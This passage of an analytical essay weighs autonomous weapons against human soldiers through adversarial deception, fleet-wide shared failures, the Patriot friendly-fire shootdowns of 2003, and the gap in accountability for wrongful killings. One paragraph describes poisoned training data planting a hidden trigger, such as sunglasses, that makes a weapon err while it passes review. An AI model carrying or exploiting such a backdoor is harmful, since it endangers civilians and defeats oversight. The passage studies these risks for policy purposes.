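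Kwik adds that causing a specific error, such as making a weapon ignore enemy soldiers and fire on friendly ones, is much harder than causing random errors that make it unreliable. But unreliability may be enough if it persuades a commander to switch the weapon off.

The law of war allows most of these tricks as ruses, including camouflage, decoys and false signals. It forbids perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status. Kwik argues that it also forbids a trick that will obviously cause a weapon to attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street. These rules won't restrain an enemy who wants a massacre.

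An enemy cannot raise *q* without limit, because it has to learn what misleads the weapon, get the materials to the right place and sometimes put its own people at risk. Surprise attacks and rapid retreats also leave little time to stage anything. But in the example, the enemy needs to stage only one encounter in seventeen to cancel the machine's advantage.

### Choosing for the worst case

Security analysts have debated the same problem in defending cities against terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to treating an attacker like an earthquake, because an attacker can find out what the defender has done and strike somewhere else.

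In their example, a defender must protect two targets, such as port cities. An attack on A has a 30 per cent chance of success and one on B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. An attack on B is more likely to succeed, so the defender might protect only B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work, and attacks A if it would not. Protecting B alone then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while protecting both lightly saves 576,000.

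The defender's original probabilities were correct, but the attacker learned something before acting. An enemy who captured an autonomous weapon could also learn before acting, by testing tricks on it and using only the successful ones in battle. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) likewise found in *Nature plays with dice* that the best way to divide a defensive budget against chance differs from the best way to divide it against an adversary.

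The minimax rule is one way to choose when the enemy also has choices. It means taking the option for which the worst result the enemy could cause is least bad. If the enemy could stage anything from none to all of the encounters, the soldiers' worst error rate is 12 per cent and the machine's is 60 per cent, so minimax favours the soldiers.

Minimax can be far too cautious. If the enemy staged only 1 per cent of encounters, soldiers would err 4.1 per cent of the time and the machine 1.6 per cent, so an army that chose soldiers would wrongly attack far more people. Minimax would also be useless if it covered every imaginable situation, because some deception would fool any soldier as well as any machine.

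Brown and Cox recommend limiting the calculation to probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. If an army had good evidence that the enemy could stage no more than 5 per cent of encounters, the machine's worst rate would be 3.95 per cent and the soldiers' 4.4 per cent, so minimax would still favour the machine. If the enemy could stage 20 per cent, the soldiers' worst rate would be much lower than the machine's. Most of the disagreement is then about how far the enemy can raise *q* and how well its tricks work.

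Computer scientists face a similar choice when they test software against attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of such testing, warns against using average resistance to attack to measure worst-case safety. It cites work in which worst-case performance fell below random guessing even as averages improved. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) agrees that a good average can hide catastrophic failures, but finds the single worst result too strict a measure for less critical uses. As a compromise, it offers conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of results, such as the worst tenth.

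*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes another compromise, which allows software to fail on a small proportion of the possible alterations to its input. This is reasonable if the alterations arise by chance. But an enemy who discovers one of the permitted failures can produce it every time, so the software can fail in a large proportion of actual encounters.

### Why driverless cars are a tempting comparison

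People often judge self-driving cars by whether they are safer than the average driver. This test is attractive because human drivers do so badly. Scharre wrote in 2016 that more than 30,000 people died on American roads each year, and he thought better automation could save many lives even without fully autonomous cars. It seems natural to accept autonomous weapons on the same terms.

The formula also applies to cars, where the situations include rain, darkness and busy junctions. But other road users rarely try to cause a crash, and they usually brake or swerve to prevent one. If a car has trouble recognising white lorries, nobody deliberately puts more of them in its path, or looks for another fault to exploit once engineers have fixed that one. A long, safe record is therefore good evidence about future driving on similar roads.

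*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, recommends adapting methods from the car industry and other civilian fields for military use. But it adds that developers must test these methods under hostile conditions that civilian engineers never had to plan for.

The contrast between roads and battlefields is not absolute, however. Fraudsters stage crashes for insurance money, and a pedestrian who knows that a driverless car will always brake has a reason to step in front of it. An attacker can also create the same situations that arise by accident. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the fear that somebody might put carefully designed stickers on a stop sign to fool a car. They observe that knocking the sign down would be easier, and that cars must cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows them over. A general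 rule might protect a weapon in a similar way, such as holding fire whenever its view is unclear, whether from fog or a smoke grenade.

Many wrongful attacks on the battlefield happen without any enemy trickery, because a civilian turns up in the wrong place. But while the mix of situations on the road hardly changes in response to a machine's weaknesses, a capable enemy will deliberately create more of the situations that the machine handles badly.

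### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that enemies deceive soldiers too. Gilmer and colleagues note that people in general fall for camouflage, disguises and smoke, and that people short of time may misread some of the images researchers design to fool software. Comparing machines that face a cunning enemy with soldiers who face none would be unfair, so the example assumes that soldiers err three times as often in staged encounters as in ordinary ones. The machine loses because staging raises its error rate much more. If soldiers also erred in 60 per cent of staged encounters, the machine would be better at every value of *q* below 100 per cent.

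So the reply works only if tricks are roughly as effective against people as against machines. To answer it, critics need to show that soldiers would have resisted a trick that fooled a machine. They have some reason to expect this in certain cases. Kwik notes that bad weather makes human observers less accurate in ways that other people can anticipate, whereas a machine might cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker.

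A second reply is that engineers can retrain or patch a machine. Once they understand a trick, they can send the correction to every weapon, and the correction will last. Armies can warn soldiers too, but soldiers forget, and some will never get the message. This is an advantage if the engineers are fast enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the enemy needs three weeks to find each new trick and the army needs one week to notice and correct it. The machine is then vulnerable a quarter of the time. If it errs in 60 per cent of staged encounters while vulnerable and 12 per cent otherwise, its average for staged encounters is 24 per cent, and the break-even share rises from 5.9 to 20 per cent.

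But the enemy also chooses when to use the trick, and can save it for a major offensive, when the machine will err at the full 60 per cent and engineers will have no time to respond. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if attackers must commit to a method first, defenders can collect examples and train against them, but if defenders must commit first, attackers can design a method around the defence. An army that has sent its weapons into battle has committed first, at least until it next updates them.

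Patches can also seem more effective than they are. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for software that controls machines, compares how much a defence helps against attackers who ignore it and against those who take it into account. A large difference means that much of the apparent benefit depended on the attacker ignoring the defence. Feldman and colleagues add that adapting an existing model changes only a small part of it, so the original's weaknesses will probably remain.

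Some patches would put civilians at greater risk. If the enemy disguises its trucks as buses, engineers could retrain the weapon to attack vehicles that look like buses, and it would then attack more real buses. A patched weapon is in effect a new weapon, so the army would have to compare it with soldiers again.

Combining several sensors should make deception harder, because a painted dummy that fools a camera may be too cold to fool a heat sensor. If each of two sensors were fooled by 60 per cent of staged scenes, independently of the other, only 36 per cent would fool both, and the break-even share would rise to about 11 per cent. But an enemy who knows about both sensors can put a stove inside the dummy, and then the failures are no longer independent.

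Extra sensors can give real protection, but the benefit also depends on how the software combines their readings. Under a simple rule that both sensors must indicate a target before the weapon attacks, an enemy must fool both to provoke a wrongful attack but only one to hide a real tank. If the rule requires only one sensor to indicate a target, the enemy must fool both to hide the tank but only one to provoke a wrongful attack.

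Separate checks can fail together even without enemy interference. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing its crew. Scharre recounts that the software mistook the aircraft for a missile, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the computer's answer. Scharre calls the three checks independent, but an operator who relies on the computer provides little independent check on it.

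Heller replies more broadly that Bo's doubts about testing "apply equally to humans". Heller concludes that problems with data and testing count against autonomous weapons only if the corresponding problems with soldiers are less serious.

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't mean the problems are equally serious. Soldiers and machines both have gaps in their training, and the seriousness of those gaps depends on how badly each performs in them and how easily an enemy can find them. Heller's reply concerns biased data and unpredictable battlefields, and doesn't consider an opponent who searches for the gaps. A machine can train in far more situations than a soldier, which is a large advantage when new circumstances arise by chance but may help little if an enemy picks a situation the designers left out.

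Developers need a lot of training data, and Kwik warns that those who get it from public datasets or outside contractors give an enemy chances to tamper with it. The enemy could make the finished weapon err whenever a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. Until then the weapon would behave normally, so it could pass an honest legal review with an accurately measured error rate of 1 per cent.

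Heller's test can survive the objection if states include enemy deception in the comparison. A state that wants the weapon would then have to show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do when both face opponents who have studied them. Testing with a standard set of tricks would not be enough, because a weapon might resist the tricks that had fooled soldiers, or an earlier weapon, and still be easy to fool in some other way. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports testing six defended programs against 432 versions of an attack, and the versions that worked best against one program often failed against others. Tests by a hostile team with time to study that particular weapon would provide much better evidence than more hours on a familiar test course.

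## The case from shared failures and worst outcomes

Identical weapons can all fail at once even if nobody is trying to fool them. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost the use of all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Every aircraft's software contained the same fault, which testers had missed. Scharre uses the case to show how a complicated system can surprise the people who built it.

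Scharre objects to autonomous weapons because of how much harm a failure could do. His argument doesn't depend on their being worse than soldiers on average. He assumes that such a weapon can do its job lawfully in most conditions, and allows that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control.

### How much damage one fault can do

Scharre treats risk as a matter of both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. In the simplest version the two multiply:

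risk = probability of failure × harm if it fails

A weapon that fails a tenth as often as another, but does a hundred times as much harm each time, is ten times as risky.

"Damage potential" is Scharre's term for the harm a weapon could do before a person could stop it. It depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks radars. Damage potential also rises with how long it takes somebody to intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

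Suppose HARM and Harpy, two anti-radar weapons, had the same fault in their targeting software. HARM flies towards its chosen radar for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong target. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Still, each weapon can destroy only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles might patrol for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first mistake.

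A flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably in every other weapon of the same type, so armies must add up the damage that all those in use at once could do. People differ more from one another, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make the same mistake in the same way.

But a shared flaw causes simultaneous errors only if something triggers it in many weapons at about the same time, as crossing the date line did for the F-22s. A faulty software update, a change of season or an enemy's trick could do this. A flaw that appears only when two rare conditions coincide would cause scattered errors, much like those of soldiers.

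### Normal accidents and the human fail-safe

Scharre expects such failures because of "normal accident" theory, which Charles Perrow developed from studies of industrial disasters. The theory applies to systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in these systems are rare but inevitable over a long enough period.

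The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

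The theory is better at explaining why designers overlook failures than at predicting how often they will happen. Any soldier or machine with a constant chance of failing will eventually fail. Good organisation can also make accidents much rarer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same rigour to all their autonomous weapons.

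Scharre would rather keep a person in the decision as a fail-safe who can step in when a weapon starts to go wrong. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American crew was steering a missile towards a suspected Serbian radar when its camera showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the crew diverted it to an empty field. A fail-safe won't always prevent the first error, and it is worth little if the person approves targets too readily. But when somebody must approve each attack, one fault is less likely to cause a series of wrongful attacks.

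### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, the air defence system that shot down the British Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003 when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The computer's description of such missiles covered many models from around the world and was so broad that a descending jet could match it. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it.

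The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, and killed both men in the aircraft. The British inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The crew was trained to react quickly and trust the system. They also knew little about other air traffic, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. American investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

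Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that the Patriots could track targets but not fire until someone made the launchers ready. This precaution contributed to a second shootdown on 2 April. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. The Patriot missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

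In its official account, US Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If this account is right, the three agreeing reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because the operators were not judging independently. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, though Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer.

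In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, destroying its radar but killing nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

The Board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, so it was wrong 18 per cent of the times it fired, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable. The danger to a pilot on a given flight was much lower, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and the Patriots shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,000. The Board noted that with about 60 batteries watching so many flights, there were millions of opportunities for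 error, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted crews to check their transponders with a controller after take-off and to get a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army revised the Patriot's software, tried out a new command post that would show crews more of the air traffic, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still too frequent in a later test of the new software, and that training had not become much longer by 2017.

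Scharre points out that the crews and their commanders regained control after each shootdown. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept attacking friendly aircraft whose transponders had failed. That is plausible, because its programming described missiles too broadly. But people stopped the Patriots mainly by changing the rules after an aircraft was lost, and commanders could do the same with an autonomous weapon if they could still reach it. Since a person approved the attack on the Tornado, the incidents are better evidence for keeping the power to halt a weapon than for requiring a person to approve each shot.

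### What an average leaves out

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army makes 1,000 attacks a day. Soldiers wrongly attack someone or something in 2 per cent of cases, and each error is independent of the others. Machines err in only 0.5 per cent of cases on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth, something triggers a shared fault and they err in 60 per cent.

| | Soldiers' wrongful attacks | Machines' wrongful attacks |
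|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | about 20 | about 5 |
| Hundredth day | about 20 | about 600 |
| Average day | 20 | 11 |
| Total over 100 days | 2,000 | 1,095 |

The soldiers' errors are independent, so they mostly even out. The soldiers make more than 30 wrongful attacks on only about one day in 80, and they exceed 40 less than once in a century. The machines make about half as many wrongful attacks overall, but more than half of those happen on a single day.

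There is a good case for going by the average anyway. Death is as bad for a civilian killed alone as for one killed with 599 others. If nobody knows when the bad day will come or whom it will harm, civilians are safer on the whole with the machines. Anyone who prefers the soldiers has to explain why avoiding a single terrible day justifies 905 additional wrongful attacks every 100 days.

The machines' true average error rate may be unknown. If the bad day comes at random, with a 1 per cent chance each day, a 30-day trial has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. A trial that missed it would show an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the soldiers'. Because the fault affects the whole fleet for a day, the trial's 30,000 attacks amount to a sample of only 30 days for detecting it. The trial would have to last about 300 days to have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad day.

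Being modestly wrong about how often bad days occur would also reverse the comparison. If bad days came once in 40 days instead of once in 100, the machines would make about as many wrongful attacks as the soldiers. People's estimates of rare failures often differ by far more than this. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

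Using the average also means treating 600 wrongful attacks in a day as only 600 times as bad as one. They may be worse than that if they hit another state's forces or citizens during a crisis, because they could start a war. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each wrongful attack kills one person and that a war would kill 50,000. If a day with 600 wrongful attacks had more than about a 1.8 per cent chance of starting that war, and the soldiers' scattered errors had no chance of starting it, the machines would cause more deaths on average than the soldiers.

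Scharre warns of a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other too fast for people to control. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones, an American share index, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Researchers dispute the causes, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices drop too quickly, but nobody has the authority to stop a war in the same way. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds that autonomous weapons could cause instability if they appeared to threaten a country's nuclear forces.

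Scharre's example of a person preventing escalation is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The false alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds, which the satellite system had registered as launches. One officer's good judgement is weak evidence of how often others would do as well. Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if his report had been different.

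The risk of escalation doesn't always count against the machines. Shared failures are especially dangerous if it takes many wrongful attacks at once to start a war. But if a single attack on the wrong ship or embassy is enough, humans making 20 errors a day create more chances for disaster than machines making 5, so the machines may be safer on most days.

### Making the worst day less bad

Armies can limit how long an autonomous weapon stays active, where it may go and how many shots it has. These limits cap the harm each weapon can do, and Scharre accepts that the risks of very simple weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings. But 600 weapons with one shot each can still make 600 wrongful attacks, so an army also needs to limit how many are active at once. Tight limits can also make a weapon less useful. An army sends a weapon like Harpy to search for hours because it doesn't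 know exactly where the enemy's radars are.

Using different software across the fleet could keep one fault from affecting every machine. Suppose half the machines in the example run one program and half run another, and each program has a bad day once in 100 days, independently of the other. Bad days would then come about every 50 days instead of every 100, but most would involve about 300 wrongful attacks instead of 600. Both programs would fail together only once in 10,000 days. The average would stay at 11 wrongful attacks a day.

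The two programs may not be independent, however. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had both mains power and backup generators. The 2011 earthquake cut the mains power and caused a tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 generators. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Two targeting programs that were trained on the same photographs, or that relied on the same satellite navigation, could also fail together.

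Stopping rules lower the average more. Suppose the machines attack in batches of 100, and a commander halts them if more than ten attacks in a batch were wrongful. A halt would almost never happen on an ordinary day. On the bad day, the machines would make about 60 wrongful attacks before the halt. If soldiers took over the remaining 900 attacks, they would add about 18 wrongful ones, for a total of 78 instead of 600. The average over all days would fall from 11 to under 6.

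This works only if the commander quickly learns which attacks were wrong. If the machines had made 500 attacks before the news arrived, about 300 would already have been wrongful. The order to stop must also get through. Scharre notes that crews can physically disable the supervised weapons on today's ships and bases, but a remote supervisor depends on software, which the same fault or an enemy hacker might disable. One precaution is to limit a weapon that loses contact to targets a person has already approved. Scharre calls this "fail-safe", as opposed to "fail-deadly", where the weapon keeps choosing targets by itself.

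Halting a weapon can be dangerous too. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft, but the troops they protected were lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

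*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American research organisation CNA, argues more broadly that common fears about autonomy ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process with other checks, and that the dangers people usually discuss pose little real risk to civilians and friendly forces. That is a fair criticism of anyone who imagines a weapon acting entirely alone. But those checks protect people only when they work. The battery that shot down the Tornado was part of a large air defence network, yet its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

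### Soldiers share mistakes too

The example is too generous to soldiers in one respect, because it treats their errors as independent. Soldiers act on the same orders, doctrine and intelligence, so many may make the same mistake if these are wrong.

In September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed what their crews took for Islamic State positions near Dayr az Zawr in Syria. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) reports that the strikes probably hit forces aligned with the Syrian government. Investigators concluded that the people involved had acted in good faith and interpreted their information reasonably. Replacing one careful pilot with another would not have helped if both relied on the same information. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes an attack on American Marines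 in Iraq partly to poor communications and a changed battle plan, and says the pilots acted properly given what they knew.

Armies train people to act more alike, so even if Scharre is right that people are idiosyncratic, training can spread a weakness through a whole force. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley describes a culture across the Patriot force of "trusting the system without question".

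Friendly fire can also come in clusters. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the war with Iran (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026). In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed one American jet and narrowly missed another (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). These counts don't show how far people or software were at fault, but they are a reason not to assume that errors happen one at a time when people are involved.

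Suppose that on one day in 100, a false intelligence report misleads a tenth of the soldiers in the example, and those misled then err in 60 per cent of their attacks. The army would make about 78 wrongful attacks that day, as many as the machines would with the stopping rule. The army would match the worst day of machines without the rule only if a false report misled nearly all its soldiers. That could happen if the error came from the top of the chain of command, for instance in an order that treated every man in a region as a fighter.

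Soldiers have some protection that a machine may lack. They can notice that the supposed enemy isn't shooting back, ask for confirmation, or refuse an order that makes no sense. Scharre's example is an order to attack friendly forces, which soldiers might dismiss as an enemy trick. Soldiers don't always question their targets or orders, and pilots far above a target may see too little to have doubts. But autonomous weapons don't remove the errors that soldiers share, because people still choose the target profile and the area. If the intelligence behind those choices is wrong, every weapon in the fleet may repeat the mistake, in addition to any errors caused by its own software.

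## The case from accountability and human judgement

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the machines erred less often than soldiers, resisted an enemy's tricks and never failed across a whole fleet. Some think somebody must answer for a wrongful killing, and that with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody who can. Others think a person should make every decision to kill, however well a machine might do it. Both objections challenge the argument's sixth premise, that no other moral consideration outweighs a reduction in wrongful killings.

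### Whom to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that a massacre would frighten other troops. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible instead, and rejects all three.

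The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame, because officers already answer for weapons that go astray. Anyone who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison may hold if the machine is merely unpredictable. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer is punished for a choice they didn't make.

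The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow doubts this would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that made people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve little.

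Sparrow's closest comparison for intelligent weapons is child soldiers. Children can make choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, but children don't understand enough to deserve blame. Sparrow expects the same to be true of intelligent weapons for the foreseeable future. If an army blames nobody for the weapons' crimes, it wrongs the victims, but automatically blaming the commanding officer may be unfair.

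The dilemma is weaker when the machine is less independent. A Harpy that dives on a radar signal has no aims of its own, and the officer who launched it can answer for the launch. Sparrow acknowledged in 2007 that existing weapons were still much like other long-range weapons. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow went further, conceding that the argument probably depends on a demanding idea of autonomy and that some weapons then in development seemed to have no agency at all. The dilemma is therefore a serious objection to weapons that learn and pursue goals in ways their users can't foresee, but not to everything that meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

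Two replies try to find a responsible person even for the more independent machines. In one, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high standing would accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. A general who volunteered could hardly complain of unfairness. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and no court should convict a general of murder on the basis of that agreement. The idea would work better for penalties that don't require guilt, such as dismissal.

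Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* proposes assigning responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among people at different levels. This works well for carelessness, for example if one officer skipped a test and another sent the weapon to the wrong area. It helps less if everyone did their job properly and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

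### Why an accident is not a war crime

Human Rights Watch (2015) made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap*, a report published with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths because of significant hurdles in both criminal and civil law. Victims might therefore see no one convicted and have no one to sue for damages.

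The main difficulty in criminal law is the mental element, or *mens rea*. To convict someone of a war crime, a court must find both a forbidden act, such as an attack on civilians, and a guilty state of mind. Heller describes three such states. A person acts with intent if they mean to commit the crime, with knowledge if they are virtually certain it will result, and with recklessness if they know it could result and go ahead anyway. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness.

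An honest mistake excludes all three. Heller gives the example of a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance he mistook for an enemy tank. Another soldier kills a small child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. Neither has committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A bombardier also commits no war crime if he aims at a military base and an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a nearby civilian area.

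The same rules apply to people who use autonomous weapons. An officer who sends one out to kill civilians is as guilty as an officer who kills them with a rifle, and Human Rights Watch doesn't dispute this. *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, a Budapest Business Journal article whose author also wrote *Mind the Gap*, accepts that a court might convict a commander of intentionally misusing a robot. The accountability gap arises when the weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or expected, because then no human had the state of mind that the crime requires.

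Commanders can also be liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. The report, quoted on this point in International Business Times' *Killer robots*, explains that this applies only if they knew or should have known about a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. It predicts that commanders would usually escape liability for what an autonomous weapon did. Heller agrees about accidents, for a simpler reason. If nobody who programmed or operated the weapon had a guilty state of mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

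But Heller thinks critics exaggerate how often this will happen. They worry about "many hands", meaning that so many people help to build, buy, test and launch a weapon that each can blame the others. Heller answers that one guilty person is enough to close the gap, and that the more people are involved, the likelier it is that one of them knew about the danger. Suppose a weapon kills police officers because it can't tell police uniforms from military ones. The officer who launched it may not have known about this weakness, while the programmer who tested the software did. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. Heller adds that the machine's records should show whether someone ordered an attack on civilians, and that an officer who keeps using a weapon after it has misbehaved can't plead ignorance.

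This is legally right, but it assumes that prosecutors can find out what the programmer knew. The programmer may work for a company in another country, and the state that used the weapon will probably hold its records. A state that wants to protect its own forces can withhold those records.

### The gap that already exists

Heller's main reply is that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one with soldiers. Armies already kill people by mistake without anyone going to prison. Heller's question is whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

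"Larger" could mean a larger number or a larger share, however. In an invented example, soldiers make 100 wrongful attacks in a campaign, of which 85 are honest mistakes and 15 are crimes. Machines doing the same job make 50, of which 48 are errors that nobody foresaw and 2 are crimes by people who misused the machines.

| | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks | 100 | 50 |
| Attacks with nobody to convict | 85 | 48 |
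| Share with nobody to convict | 85% | 96% |

The number of attacks with nobody to convict falls by nearly half, while their share rises. Heller asks about the number, so the machines do better on his question. Sparrow's principle, under which a means of fighting is wrong if it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, is closer to the share. The machines fail that test, but so do the soldiers if responsibility means a criminal conviction. If the wrong is leaving victims without an answer, the number seems the better measure, because the machines leave fewer victims in that position.

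Sparrow could reply that holding someone responsible involves more than convicting them. Investigators can ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired. They may decide that he was careless but not criminal, and his superiors can discipline or retrain him. Relatives may get an explanation and an apology. With a machine, investigators can question the officer who launched it and study its records, but they may never learn why it attacked that target. This is a real difference, but it depends on how well people understand the weapon. If a simple machine attacked because a vehicle matched a known shape, its attack might be easier to explain than a frightened young soldier's decision to fire.

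Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the accountability gap already exists but denies that we must tolerate it. She attributes it partly to a legal framework aimed at intended harm, and partly to a lack of political will and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can feel blameless. The person who estimates the casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" may hide failures that the same organisation will repeat.

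Bo fears that AI will make this worse by adding more people and more layers of decisions. She expects courts to pay more attention to whether people failed to supervise a weapon or knowingly took risks with it, and less to whether they meant to kill civilians. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites aviation research that found responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The nearest soldier could become a scapegoat in the same way.

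Bo is right that governments could close much of the gap if they wanted to, but her argument is a reason to change the law for both soldiers and machines, and doesn't show that machines are worse. Such a change could affect Heller's comparison. If courts could convict people for negligent killings, some soldiers who now go free would be guilty, and so would some officers who launched weapons they didn't understand. The remaining gap would depend on how easily prosecutors could prove negligence in each case. Bo points out that if a weapon is a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow, it may be impossible to establish what its user should have foreseen. That would be a reason to prefer weapons that investigators can understand, even if more opaque ones did slightly better in tests.

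### Compensation without a culprit

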